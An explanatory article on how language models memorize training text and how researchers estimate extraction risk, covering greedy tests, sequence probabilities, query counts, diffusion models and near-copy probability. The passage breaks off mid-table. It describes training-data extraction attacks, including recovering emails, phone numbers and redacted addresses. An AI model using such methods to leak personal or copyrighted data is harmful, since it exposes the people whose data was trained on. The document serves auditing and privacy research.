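# Extracting training data from language models with beam search, and estimating the risk

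## How language models come to repeat their training text

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers build one by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing, such as web pages, books, code and email. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar, common facts and habits of style. But some passages affect the weights so strongly that the model can reproduce them word for word. These passages may come from a copyrighted novel or contain someone's phone number, so it matters how likely the model is to produce them.

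Anyone who has both a model's weights and a passage can calculate the chance that the model will produce an exact copy of it. The chance of a near-copy, with a changed comma or a swapped word, is harder to calculate because there are too many possible variants to check one by one. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) proposed following a few of the most probable continuations at once and adding up the probabilities of the near-copies among them. This sum is a guaranteed minimum for the total chance of a near-copy.

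### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. Meta's LLaMA 1 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities for the next token are called the next-token distribution.

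To generate text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating 50 tokens takes 50 runs. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single token that differs from a memorized passage can cause the rest of the text to differ too.

The decoding scheme is the rule for picking the next token. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and only five tokens have any probability. The second column of the table gives the model's own distribution, and the other columns show what common schemes do to it (figures rounded).

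| Next token | Model's distribution | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.17 |
| roof | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. The other schemes draw tokens at random. Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. T = 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which increases the lead of "mat", and T = 2 makes them more even.

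Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain to sum to 1. With k = 2, the kept tokens have a combined probability of 0.75, so the probability of "mat" rises to 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. If that total is 0.8, "mat" and "floor" fall short, so "sofa" is kept too. If "mat" alone had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, while top-k would still keep two.

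Developers cut off the tail to improve the quality of the text. Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have a significant chance of being picked. Cutting off the tail also affects copying, because it makes the remaining tokens more probable and the others impossible. With k = 2, for example, sampling can never produce "sofa". The chance of reproducing a passage therefore depends on the decoding scheme as well as the model.

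### Memorization and extraction

Memorization is a property of a model's weights. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes it as a model giving unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that the weights encode information about that sequence. Extraction is narrower because it requires someone to prompt the model and get the memorized sequence as output. Weights can encode a passage that no known prompt reliably produces, so a failed extraction attempt does not show that the passage is absent from the weights.

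The difference was disputed after *The New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper showed that GPT-4, when given the opening of a *Times* article, would continue with hundreds of words of the original, with few changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model with atypical prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the *Times* if measured in the right way, suggesting that the result depended on the method used to get it.

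Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, answer that memorization happens during training and that a prompt only reveals it. They are right. All the information in Cowen's toothpick comes from the person measuring it, whereas a model that continues one particular article from its first lines is using information in its weights. OpenAI's complaint is still relevant to how often ordinary users would see such a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann use a separate word, regurgitation, for any output of a near-exact copy, whether or not the user was trying to get one.

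### Why some passages stick

Repetition in the training text is the best-documented cause. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion weights. They used passages from its training set, an 825-gigabyte public collection called The Pile. The share of passages the models could reproduce rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times each passage occurred in the collection.

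Removing duplicates before training reduces memorization. Carlini and colleagues compared two models on another dataset and looked at sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. The model whose developers had removed repeated strings memorized 1.2 percent of these sequences, while the model with the duplicates left in memorized 3.6 percent. The benefit disappeared for the most heavily repeated sequences, probably because the filter had missed slightly altered copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that removing duplicates reduces the amount of memorized text that models generate tenfold.

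Partial repetition also seems to contribute to memorization, at least in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares memorized sequences with others that were equally hard for the model at the start and that it initially learned at the same pace. The memorized sequences usually shared far more short runs of text with the rest of the data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap count was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. For one model on a set of Enron emails, the memorized sequences had less overlap than the others until the comparison used longer runs.

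Larger models also reproduce more of their training text. Among the GPT-Neo models, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of reproducible passages by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. Larger models might just be better at guessing, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

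How models come to repeat rare text is less settled. The theoretical argument is that writing contains many one-off items, such as unusual names and serial numbers, that no general pattern predicts, so a model can get them right only by storing them. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from all stages of training. They compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer.

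For the frequent passages, updates from the rest of the training data kept moving the weights away from the memorized solution, and repetition seems to have restored it. Those updates mostly did not affect the rare passages, which stayed memorized without repetition. Much of this happened early in training. After 10,000 steps, greedy decoding from the 1-billion-weight model already got more than 80 percent of the tokens in memorized passages right. The explanation is plausible but not proven, since each group had only 32 passages.

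Rare text is still not easy to memorize. *Memory Dial* (2026) varied how strongly training pushed a model to memorize, and at every setting the model predicted sequences of rare tokens less well than sequences of common ones. Part of that gap must exist because common words are easier to guess in any text. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that their models, small by current standards, rarely memorized text that occurred only once. Rarity makes storing a passage more useful for prediction, but repetition and model size are much better guides to whether a model will reproduce it.

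### The greedy test

Researchers developed the usual way to measure this in 2022 and 2023. The tester takes a passage known to be in the training data and splits it into a prefix and a target suffix. The model receives the prefix as a prompt and continues it once by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extractable if every token of the continuation matches the suffix. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model outputs it when prompted with "My phone number is". The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that are extractable.

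The standard lengths are 50 tokens of prefix and 50 of suffix, which *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) also uses. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions a version with 32 of each. Fifty tokens are about 25 words in The Pile, which is longer than a typical sentence.

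A match of 50 tokens is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared a large training set with news articles written after the set was created. Excluding direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 to be safe.

Extraction rates depend heavily on which passages are tested and how much of each one the model is given. On the sample weighted towards repeated text, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33 percent of suffixes after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. Rates are far lower on randomly chosen text, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1 percent of The Pile is extractable from the same model. They used samples because testing the whole collection would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years.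 More recently, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran the 50-token test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and got exact copies for 0.74 percent of them.

The test suits completion models, which continue the text they receive. A chatbot has had further training to reply in conversation, so it may answer the prefix instead of continuing it.

Requiring an exact match also makes the test brittle. When Eichin and colleagues re-ran it on passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by the Pythia models, 10 to 20 percent failed. In those, only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. The test also misses passages that a model would often reproduce under random sampling, because it checks only one output.

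### Auditors, attackers and what they can see

Only someone who already has the text can run the greedy test, such as an auditor checking how readily the model reproduces a passage. An attacker wants text they do not have, so they must invent prompts and then work out whether a convincing output is real training data or fabricated text.

Nasr and colleagues use "discoverable memorization" for what the auditor measures and "extractable memorization" for what the attacker can get. The terms can be confusing because many papers, including the one by Carlini and colleagues, call a passage "extractable" when it passes the auditor's test.

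Attackers and auditors have reported very different amounts of memorized text. An early attack on GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorized examples from a 40-gigabyte training set, while auditors found that many models could reproduce roughly 1 percent of their training data. Nasr and colleagues attributed most of this gap to how outputs were checked. Earlier attackers had looked up outputs by hand with a search engine. An automatic comparison with the full training data showed that the same kind of attack had been producing far more training text than anyone had confirmed.

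An auditor's result describes what a model does when given the true opening of a passage, which a stranger may have no way of knowing. The beam search of Cooper, Lemley and colleagues is an auditor's tool because counting near-copies requires the target suffix.

What either party can do also depends on their access to the model. With the weights, they can compute the full next-token distribution at every position of any text and use any decoding scheme. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published the training data as well as the weights, but many others release only the weights.

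A second level of access is an interface that returns some probabilities along with the text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes one that returns the log probability of each token the model generates, plus up to five of the most likely candidates at that position. This is much less information than the weights provide, because the next token of the passage being tested may not be among those candidates.

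At the third level, the user sees only generated text. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2025, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignored requests for token probabilities and always left the corresponding response field empty. In a post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities either, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. With text alone, a tester can estimate a probability only by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the output copies the training text. Attacks are still possible. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries.

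## The probability that a model reproduces an exact passage

The greedy test gives a yes or a no, and both can mislead. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage for which Pythia's 12-billion-weight model ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions of the suffix. The correct token ranked second at the 37th position, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the rest of its output diverged from the original. When given the correct token there, the model ranked every remaining correct token first. Top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduces the whole suffix 16.2 percent of the time, although the greedy test counts the passage as not extractable.

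Other misses look like small factual errors. In a Wikipedia article on a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding produced 1984 as the year he competed at the Olympics, while the original has 1988. Sampling produced the true suffix 9 percent of the time.

These misses happen because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.55 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while another has a probability of 0.45 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a text with a probability of 0.055, so it always misses the text with a probability of 0.45.

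Extracting a passage with greedy decoding doesn't show how likely the model is to produce it when sampled. If the model gives each of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. Sampling from the model's full distribution reproduces it about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005.

### Multiplying the token probabilities

The exact extraction probability, p, is the chance that one query with the prefix returns the target suffix token for token. For that to happen, the model has to produce the first suffix token, then the second given the first, and so on to the end. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its steps. For a suffix of 50 tokens, z₁ to z₅₀:

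p = q(z₁ | prefix) × q(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × q(z₅₀ | prefix, z₁ … z₄₉)

The bar means "given", and q is a token's probability after the decoding scheme has altered the model's distribution. Under top-k sampling, q is the rescaled probability for a token in the top k and zero for any other token.

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a suffix probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. If the k tokens kept at each step have combined probabilities of 0.8, 1 and 0.625, rescaling changes the suffix's probabilities to 0.75, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.54, twice the 0.27 given by the original probabilities.

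Top-k sampling sets the probability of every token outside the top k to zero, which often matters more than its rescaling of the rest. If even one token of the suffix is outside the top k, p is zero, and no number of queries will return the passage under that setting. Hayes and colleagues found this for about 9,000 of 10,000 suffixes from the Enron emails, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and k = 40. Sampling from the full distribution gives every suffix some chance of appearing, though often a tiny one.

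In practice the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store:

ln p = ln q(z₁ | prefix) + … + ln q(z₅₀ | prefix, z₁ … z₄₉)

Raising *e* to the power of this sum gives p. Dividing the sum by 50 first gives the typical probability per token (the geometric mean). Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extractable when p is at least 0.001, a threshold supported by tests on text the models had not seen. Even p = 0.001 requires a typical probability of about 0.87 per token over 50 tokens.

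For example, Meta's LLaMA 1 13B reproduces a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with probability p = 0.1431, a geometric mean of about 0.96 per token. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different text, which has a probability of 0.1477. The greedy test therefore misses this passage, even though the model returns it word for word about once in seven queries.

Every factor in the product is at most 1, so p never increases as a suffix gets longer. Values of p are therefore comparable only between suffixes of the same length.

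### Scoring a passage without generating it

The tester already knows the suffix, so the software can feed the whole 100-token passage into the model in one run, called a forward pass. At every position, the model computes a distribution for the next token using only the tokens up to that point. The distribution at position 50 covers the first suffix token, and the one at position 99 covers the last.

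At each of these positions, the software applies the top-k rule, looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the passage and adds the logarithm of that probability to the total. This is called teacher forcing because the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compare the computation needed for teacher forcing and greedy decoding by counting how many tokens the model has to process. Teacher forcing takes 100 and greedy decoding 99, since greedy decoding never needs to process its last output token. But teacher forcing, which is also the more informative measurement, is much faster in practice because it processes the whole passage in parallel, while greedy decoding has to generate its tokens one after another.

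A tester can reuse the same pass for other estimates with almost no extra computation. A tester who stores the probability at each position can move the boundary between prefix and suffix and add up a different set of logarithms. Storing the full distributions also lets the tester recalculate p for another value of k, another temperature or nucleus sampling.

All this requires the full next-token distributions, and so in practice usually the weights.

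Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by sampling. They took 250 Wikipedia passages from The Pile, generated 1,000 continuations of each with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and counted the exact copies. The frequency of exact copies matched the probabilities they had calculated from a single query per passage.

### How many queries it takes

A probability of one in seven does not mean that seven queries are enough. If one query returns the passage with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one copy is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at least some confidence c, such as 0.95, gives (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of queries:

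n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For the *Gatsby* passage, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.8569) is −0.154. Their ratio is 19.4, so it takes 20 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the exact text at least once. Seven queries give a 66 percent chance. The table shows how the required number of queries grows as p falls.

| p | Average wait (1/p) | Queries for 50% | Queries for 95% | Queries for 99% |
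|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1431 | 7 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When p is small, about 3/p queries give a 95 percent chance of producing the passage at least once. A passage at the threshold of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 queries, which is easy for a script but far more than a person would type.

Hayes and colleagues call a passage "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if n queries return it at least once with confidence p. They write p_z for the probability that a single query returns it. They deliberately recommend no values for n or p. A one-in-ten chance of leaking may be acceptable for a stock phrase but not for a credit card number, especially as an attacker can often check whether a number is real.

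### Measurements on the Enron emails

The main experiments used 10,000 Enron emails from The Pile, the standard 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the suffixes from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With enough queries, sampling could extract 9.04 percent, about seven times as many. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07 percent with greedy decoding and 16.07 percent with sampling. More queries cannot raise these sampling rates, because top-k sampling gives all the other suffixes a probability of zero.

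The greedy rate is too high for someone who sends only one or two queries, though someone who sends thousands can see far more copying than it suggests. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, the share of emails that sampling would return with 50 percent confidence reached the greedy rate only after about 17 queries, and with 99.9 percent confidence after about 169. In the formula, both results give p of about 0.04, so the greedy rate for this model equals the share of emails with at least a one-in-25 chance of appearing in a single query.

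The greedy test can also wrongly rank models by how much training data they leak. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the same collection. Under sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of queries and every confidence level tested.

Hayes and colleagues studied repetition using phone numbers that occur several times in The Pile. They used each number as the target and the text before it as the prefix. Both rates rose with the number of copies, and the gap between them widened. The greedy test therefore misses the most among heavily repeated text, which is the text most at risk of extraction.

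The sampling scheme had a less regular effect. For a single query and a confidence of 10 percent, k = 2 gave a rate of about 1.5 percent, while k = 40 and k = 80 stayed below the greedy rate of 1.3 percent. With more queries, the larger values of k exceeded the greedy rate. A larger k lowers p for passages the model is confident about, but allows passages that a smaller k rules out. Nucleus sampling and temperature showed a similar pattern.

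With so many queries, the model might also by chance generate text it was not trained on. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 messages from a spam collection outside the training data. At 90 percent confidence, 500,000 queries would return 0.3 percent of these messages, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron emails.

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library from Meta that includes this measure among several kinds of privacy test for machine learning models. In the paper's demonstration, Pythia's 12-billion-weight model had p above 0.01 for 6.8 percent of 10,000 Enron emails and above 0.5 for 1.4 percent. Greedy decoding extracted 4.5 percent. So at least two thirds of the emails that greedy decoding extracts would appear in no more than half of sampled outputs.

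Hayes and colleagues had reported a greedy rate of 3.07 percent for the same model, also on 10,000 Enron emails. Melis and colleagues warn that they could not match the earlier selection of emails exactly, because the original paper does not fully describe it. An extraction rate depends on which passages are sampled, unlike the value of p for one passage.

### What the number depends on

The query formula assumes that every query is an independent draw from the same distribution. A service that returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt would break this assumption, as would a chat in which earlier replies remain part of the input. A limit on the number of queries leaves p unchanged but lowers the chance of seeing the passage.

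The calculation also takes the prefix as given, so it leaves out the chance that anyone would type those 50 tokens. A different prompt would give a different p, even for the same suffix.

p applies to one decoding scheme. A value calculated for k = 40 and a temperature of 1 may be wrong for a user who has changed the settings.

A non-zero p does not show that a passage is extractable in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages whose probability is too high to explain by predictability alone, and which a realistic number of queries would almost certainly return. The second condition matters because, for some books, probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ can be evidence of memorization, and the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁷ queries to see such a passage.

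### Models that do not write from left to right

The product of token probabilities relies on generating tokens in a fixed order. Diffusion language models, a newer type, have no such order. They start from a text in which placeholders, called masks, replace some or all of the tokens, and they fill in the masked positions over multiple steps. A step can fill several positions anywhere in the text, and the model predicts each token independently of the others filled in that step.

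*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the calculation to these models. The tester masks any chosen set of tokens in a training passage and picks an order in which the model will recover them. For that order, the probability of an exact copy is again a product, this time of the probability of each correct token given the tokens visible before its step began. Because the order can vary from run to run, the tester averages the result over many random orders.

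They checked the method on 200 passages with a 1.1-billion-weight diffusion model they had trained themselves, masking 20 to 30 percent of the tokens. Estimates averaged over 1,024 random masks agreed closely with the share of exact copies in 100,000 generated texts. Averaging over masks still takes far less computation than sampling, but it doesn't give the exact probability that can be computed in a single pass for left-to-right models.

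The number of steps affects the probability. Suppose two masked tokens should read "New York", and the model considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. If it fills both positions in one step, each correct token has a probability of 0.5, so the pair has a probability of 0.25, and "New Angeles" is just as likely. If it fills them one after the other, "New" has a probability of 0.5 and "York" then has a probability near 1, so the pair has a probability of about 0.5.

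Luo and colleagues prove that, when tokens are recovered in a fixed order, splitting the recovery into smaller steps never lowers the probability of an exact copy. The proof assumes that seeing more correct tokens never makes the remaining ones harder to recover. Their experiments support the result as a general tendency, because the success rate rose as the number of steps increased from one to one per token.

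A diffusion model that generates one token per step in reading order works like an ordinary language model. Luo and colleagues infer that left-to-right generation sets the upper limit for exact copying. But the theorem compares different settings of the same model, so it cannot show whether a separately trained left-to-right model memorizes more.

One experiment compared a left-to-right model with a diffusion model of the same size. Both were trained on the same data, then fine-tuned on Enron emails and prompted with the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses. For 213 of the addresses, the left-to-right model had at least a 50 percent chance of returning the address within 10,000 queries. The diffusion model reached that threshold for 16 addresses, even when generating one token per step. LLaDA-8B, a much larger diffusion model trained on about 150 times as much text, reached it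 for 179.

That comparison gave both models only the text before the address. Wang and Asokan (2026) argue in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that this understates the risk, because a diffusion model can also use the text after a gap. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and another diffusion model, Dream-7B, and gave them 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. Splitting those 50 tokens between the start and the end of the passage produced up to three times as many exact copies as taking them all from the start.

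The difference matters most when an attacker has a document with only the personal details redacted. LLaDA-8B then recovered 40.5 percent of email addresses, compared with 35.9 percent for a left-to-right model of similar size that used greedy decoding and only the preceding text. The left-to-right model recovered more than LLaDA-8B when the attacker sampled several candidate addresses from it and ranked them by how well the following text fitted. The lower leakage that Luo and colleagues found therefore applies when the attacker has only the text before the secret, and much of that advantage disappears when the attacker also has the text after it.

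## Counting near-copies, and why sampling is too slow

The exact extraction probability covers only the target suffix itself. A continuation that drops a comma, adds a space or corrects a typo counts as a failure, although most readers would call it the same passage. For example, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on Meta's Llama 2 70B. Two versions of the passage differ only in whether a space follows the dash in "money—that". The exact copy had a probability below 0.001, so the passage does not count as extractable under the exact measure. With near-copies included, the probability was at least 0.777.

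Researchers first approached the problem by relaxing the greedy test. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) mainly studied why filters that block exact copies fail. They also repeated the test that Carlini and colleagues had run on GPT-Neo, but accepted any continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75. BLEU, which comes from machine translation research, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The looser rule as much as doubled the share of passages that counted as memorized. Ippolito and colleagues chose the cut-off by reading examples and warned that it could count too many passages or too few. They credit Lee and colleagues (2021) with an earlier definition that used edit distance.

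Model developers have since published similar figures. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gives rates for both exact and approximate memorization. The approximate rate was higher but still low, and for some kinds of training data the two rates were equal.

These tests use only the model's first-choice output for each passage. They can show that this output is close to the original, but not how often a user who samples from the model would get something close. Estimating that frequency requires a definition of "close" and a way to add up the probabilities of all the texts that meet it.

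### Two ways to measure distance

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The two can disagree sharply when a continuation is slightly out of step with the original. In this example each word is one token, and the continuation starts with an extra "so":

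| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | the | ship | left | port | at | dawn |
| Continuation | so | the | ship | left | port | at |

No position matches, so the Hamming distance is 6, the largest possible value. The edit distance is 2, because deleting "so" and adding "dawn" at the end restores the target. The same one-token shift in a 50-token suffix with no repeated tokens would give a Hamming distance of 50 and an edit distance of 2.

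Shifts like this occur in real outputs. Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia's 12-billion-weight model with the start of a Wikipedia article on a Polish village. With greedy decoding, the model wrote that the village is "south-west" of a nearby town, while the original has "east". The longer phrase pushed everything after it two positions to the right, so the last two tokens of the original no longer fitted in the output. The edit distance is 5: three edits at the changed word and two at the end. The Hamming distance is much larger because most of the later tokens are in the wrong positions.

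The edit distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, since replacing each mismatched token is one way to edit one text into the other. A single insertion or deletion changes a text's length, so two texts of equal length can be one edit apart only if that edit is a substitution. An extra or missing comma therefore usually counts as two edits, one for the comma and one at the end of the suffix to restore the length. The two distances accept the same texts at tolerances of 0 and 1, and the edit distance accepts more from 2 upwards.

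Software finds the edit distance by filling in a table. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i tokens of the continuation and the first j tokens of the target. Along the edges, D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning a text into nothing takes one deletion per token and building it from nothing takes one insertion per token. Every other entry is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a token from the continuation
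- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a token from the target
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two current tokens differ

The last entry, D(50, 50), is the answer. Filling in the table takes about 2,500 small steps, which is negligible compared with running the model.

### Where to draw the line

In their main experiments, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues accept an edit distance of up to 5 on a 50-token suffix. Of five greedy outputs that Hayes and colleagues print in full or in part, two fall within this limit: the article on the village, at exactly 5 edits, and the one on the Japanese handball player, which differs from the original only in an Olympic year that occurs twice. The other three exceed the limit, at 6, 8 and 11 edits.

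The output at distance 6 comes from an article on a sea snail. It matches 44 of the 50 tokens, but near the end it starts a section headed "Description" where the original has "Distribution". Any fixed limit produces borderline cases like this. Sampling would return the exact original of each of the three rejected passages between 7.5 and 16.2 percent of the time. So even when the greedy test allows near-copies, it can miss passages that sampling would return, because it checks only one output.

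Both distances also treat all tokens as equally important. The handball article counts as a near-copy even though the year is wrong, and so would a phone number with one wrong token, which would be useless. A changed comma in a novel adds at least as much to the distance as either error. A tolerance that suits prose may therefore be too loose for short pieces of personal data. A tolerance of 50 would accept every 50-token text.

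### Adding up the probabilities

One query returns exactly one continuation, so the chance of getting any of several texts is the sum of their separate chances. The near-copy extraction probability, written p_ε here, applies this to every text within a tolerance ε of the target suffix:

p_ε = sum of P(v | prefix) over all 50-token texts v with distance(v, target suffix) ≤ ε

P(v | prefix) is the probability of the continuation v under the chosen decoding scheme, calculated like p as a product of token probabilities. When ε = 0, the sum includes only the target suffix, so p_ε equals p. Raising the tolerance ε can only add texts to the sum, so p_ε never falls. A passage counts as extractable when p_ε is at least 0.001, the same threshold as for exact copies.

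Meta's LLaMA 1 13B reproduces the *Gatsby* passage exactly with a probability of 0.1431. The greedy continuation, which is a near-copy, has a probability of 0.1477, and another near-copy has 0.0671. Including these two raises the total to 0.3579, so a user would see one of the three about once in three queries. Seven queries give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, whereas the exact text alone needs 20. The true value of p_ε is higher than this total, because the model can produce other near-copies too.

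A passage can also cross the threshold when no single version of it does. For example, twenty near-copies with a probability of 0.0001 each add up to 0.002. If one token of the exact copy falls outside the top k, the exact copy has a probability of zero, but a version with a different token at that position may still be very likely.

Hayes and colleagues had already extended their definition to near-copies in 2024 by adding a tolerance ε alongside the number of queries and the confidence. They left the choice of distance measure to the user and reported measurements only for exact copies, since they had no efficient way to calculate the sum.

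### Too many texts to check

For the Hamming distance, the texts in the sum are easy to count. There are C(50, r) ways to choose which r tokens of a 50-token suffix to change, and each can be replaced by any of the 31,999 other tokens in LLaMA 1's vocabulary. So C(50, r) × 31,999^r texts differ from the suffix in exactly r tokens.

| Substitutions allowed | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| up to 1 | 1,599,951 |
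| up to 2 | about 1.25 trillion |
| up to 5 | about 7 × 10²⁸ |

For edit distances of 2 or more the numbers are at least as large, because insertions and deletions are allowed as well.

Teacher forcing gives the exact probability of a text in one pass, but it is too slow for this many texts. A pass over the original passage gives the model's predictions for that passage only. Changing the tenth token changes every later prediction, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it, so each variant needs its own calculation. Even at a million variants per second, scoring the 1.25 trillion texts for one passage would take about two weeks.

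Nearly all of that work would be wasted on texts the model will almost never generate, such as a famous sentence with one "the" replaced by "jazz". Top-k sampling rules out most of these texts because, with k = 40, at most 40 tokens are possible at each changed position instead of 31,999. But allowing up to five substitutions still leaves as many as 200 trillion texts with some chance of being generated. A practical method has to find the few that carry most of the probability without listing the rest.

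### Sampling until something matches

An alternative is to sample texts from the model. The tester sends the prefix M times, measures the distance between each continuation and the target suffix, and divides the number of near-copies by M. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment approaches p_ε. It works with any distance measure and does not require the model's weights.

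The first difficulty is getting any hit. The query formula for exact copies also works here, with p_ε in place of p. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit therefore again takes 299 samples when p_ε is 0.01 and 2,995 when it is 0.001. With only 20 samples, the chance is about 18 percent when p_ε is 0.01 and 2 percent when it is 0.001.

A hit shows that the model can produce a near-copy, but one or two hits are too few to estimate how often it does. At p_ε = 0.001, a run of 2,995 samples contains three hits on average. About one run in five contains at most one hit, which puts the estimate at a third of the true value or less. Almost as many runs contain five hits or more, which puts the estimate at least two thirds too high. After 3,000 samples without a hit, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that p_ε is below about 0.001.

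### How many samples a reliable estimate takes

The size of the error follows from the variance of a single sample. Score each continuation 1 if it is a near-copy and 0 if it is not. The score is 1 with probability p_ε, so its variance is p_ε(1 − p_ε). Averaging M independent scores divides the variance by M, and the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of the result:

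standard error = √( p_ε(1 − p_ε) / M )

Whether an error is large depends on the size of the probability. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if p_ε is 0.3, but it is as large as the quantity itself if p_ε is 0.001. So the tester sets a limit η (eta) on the relative error, such as 0.1 for 10 percent, and requires the standard error to be at most η × p_ε. Squaring both sides gives:

p_ε(1 − p_ε) / M ≤ η² p_ε²

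Solving for M:

M ≥ (1 − p_ε) / (η² p_ε) ≈ 1 / (η² p_ε)

The approximation holds when p_ε is small, because 1 − p_ε is then close to 1. For a 10 percent error at the threshold of 0.001, it gives 1/(0.01 × 0.001), or 100,000 samples.

| p_ε | Samples for one hit (95%) | Samples for 10% error | Samples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
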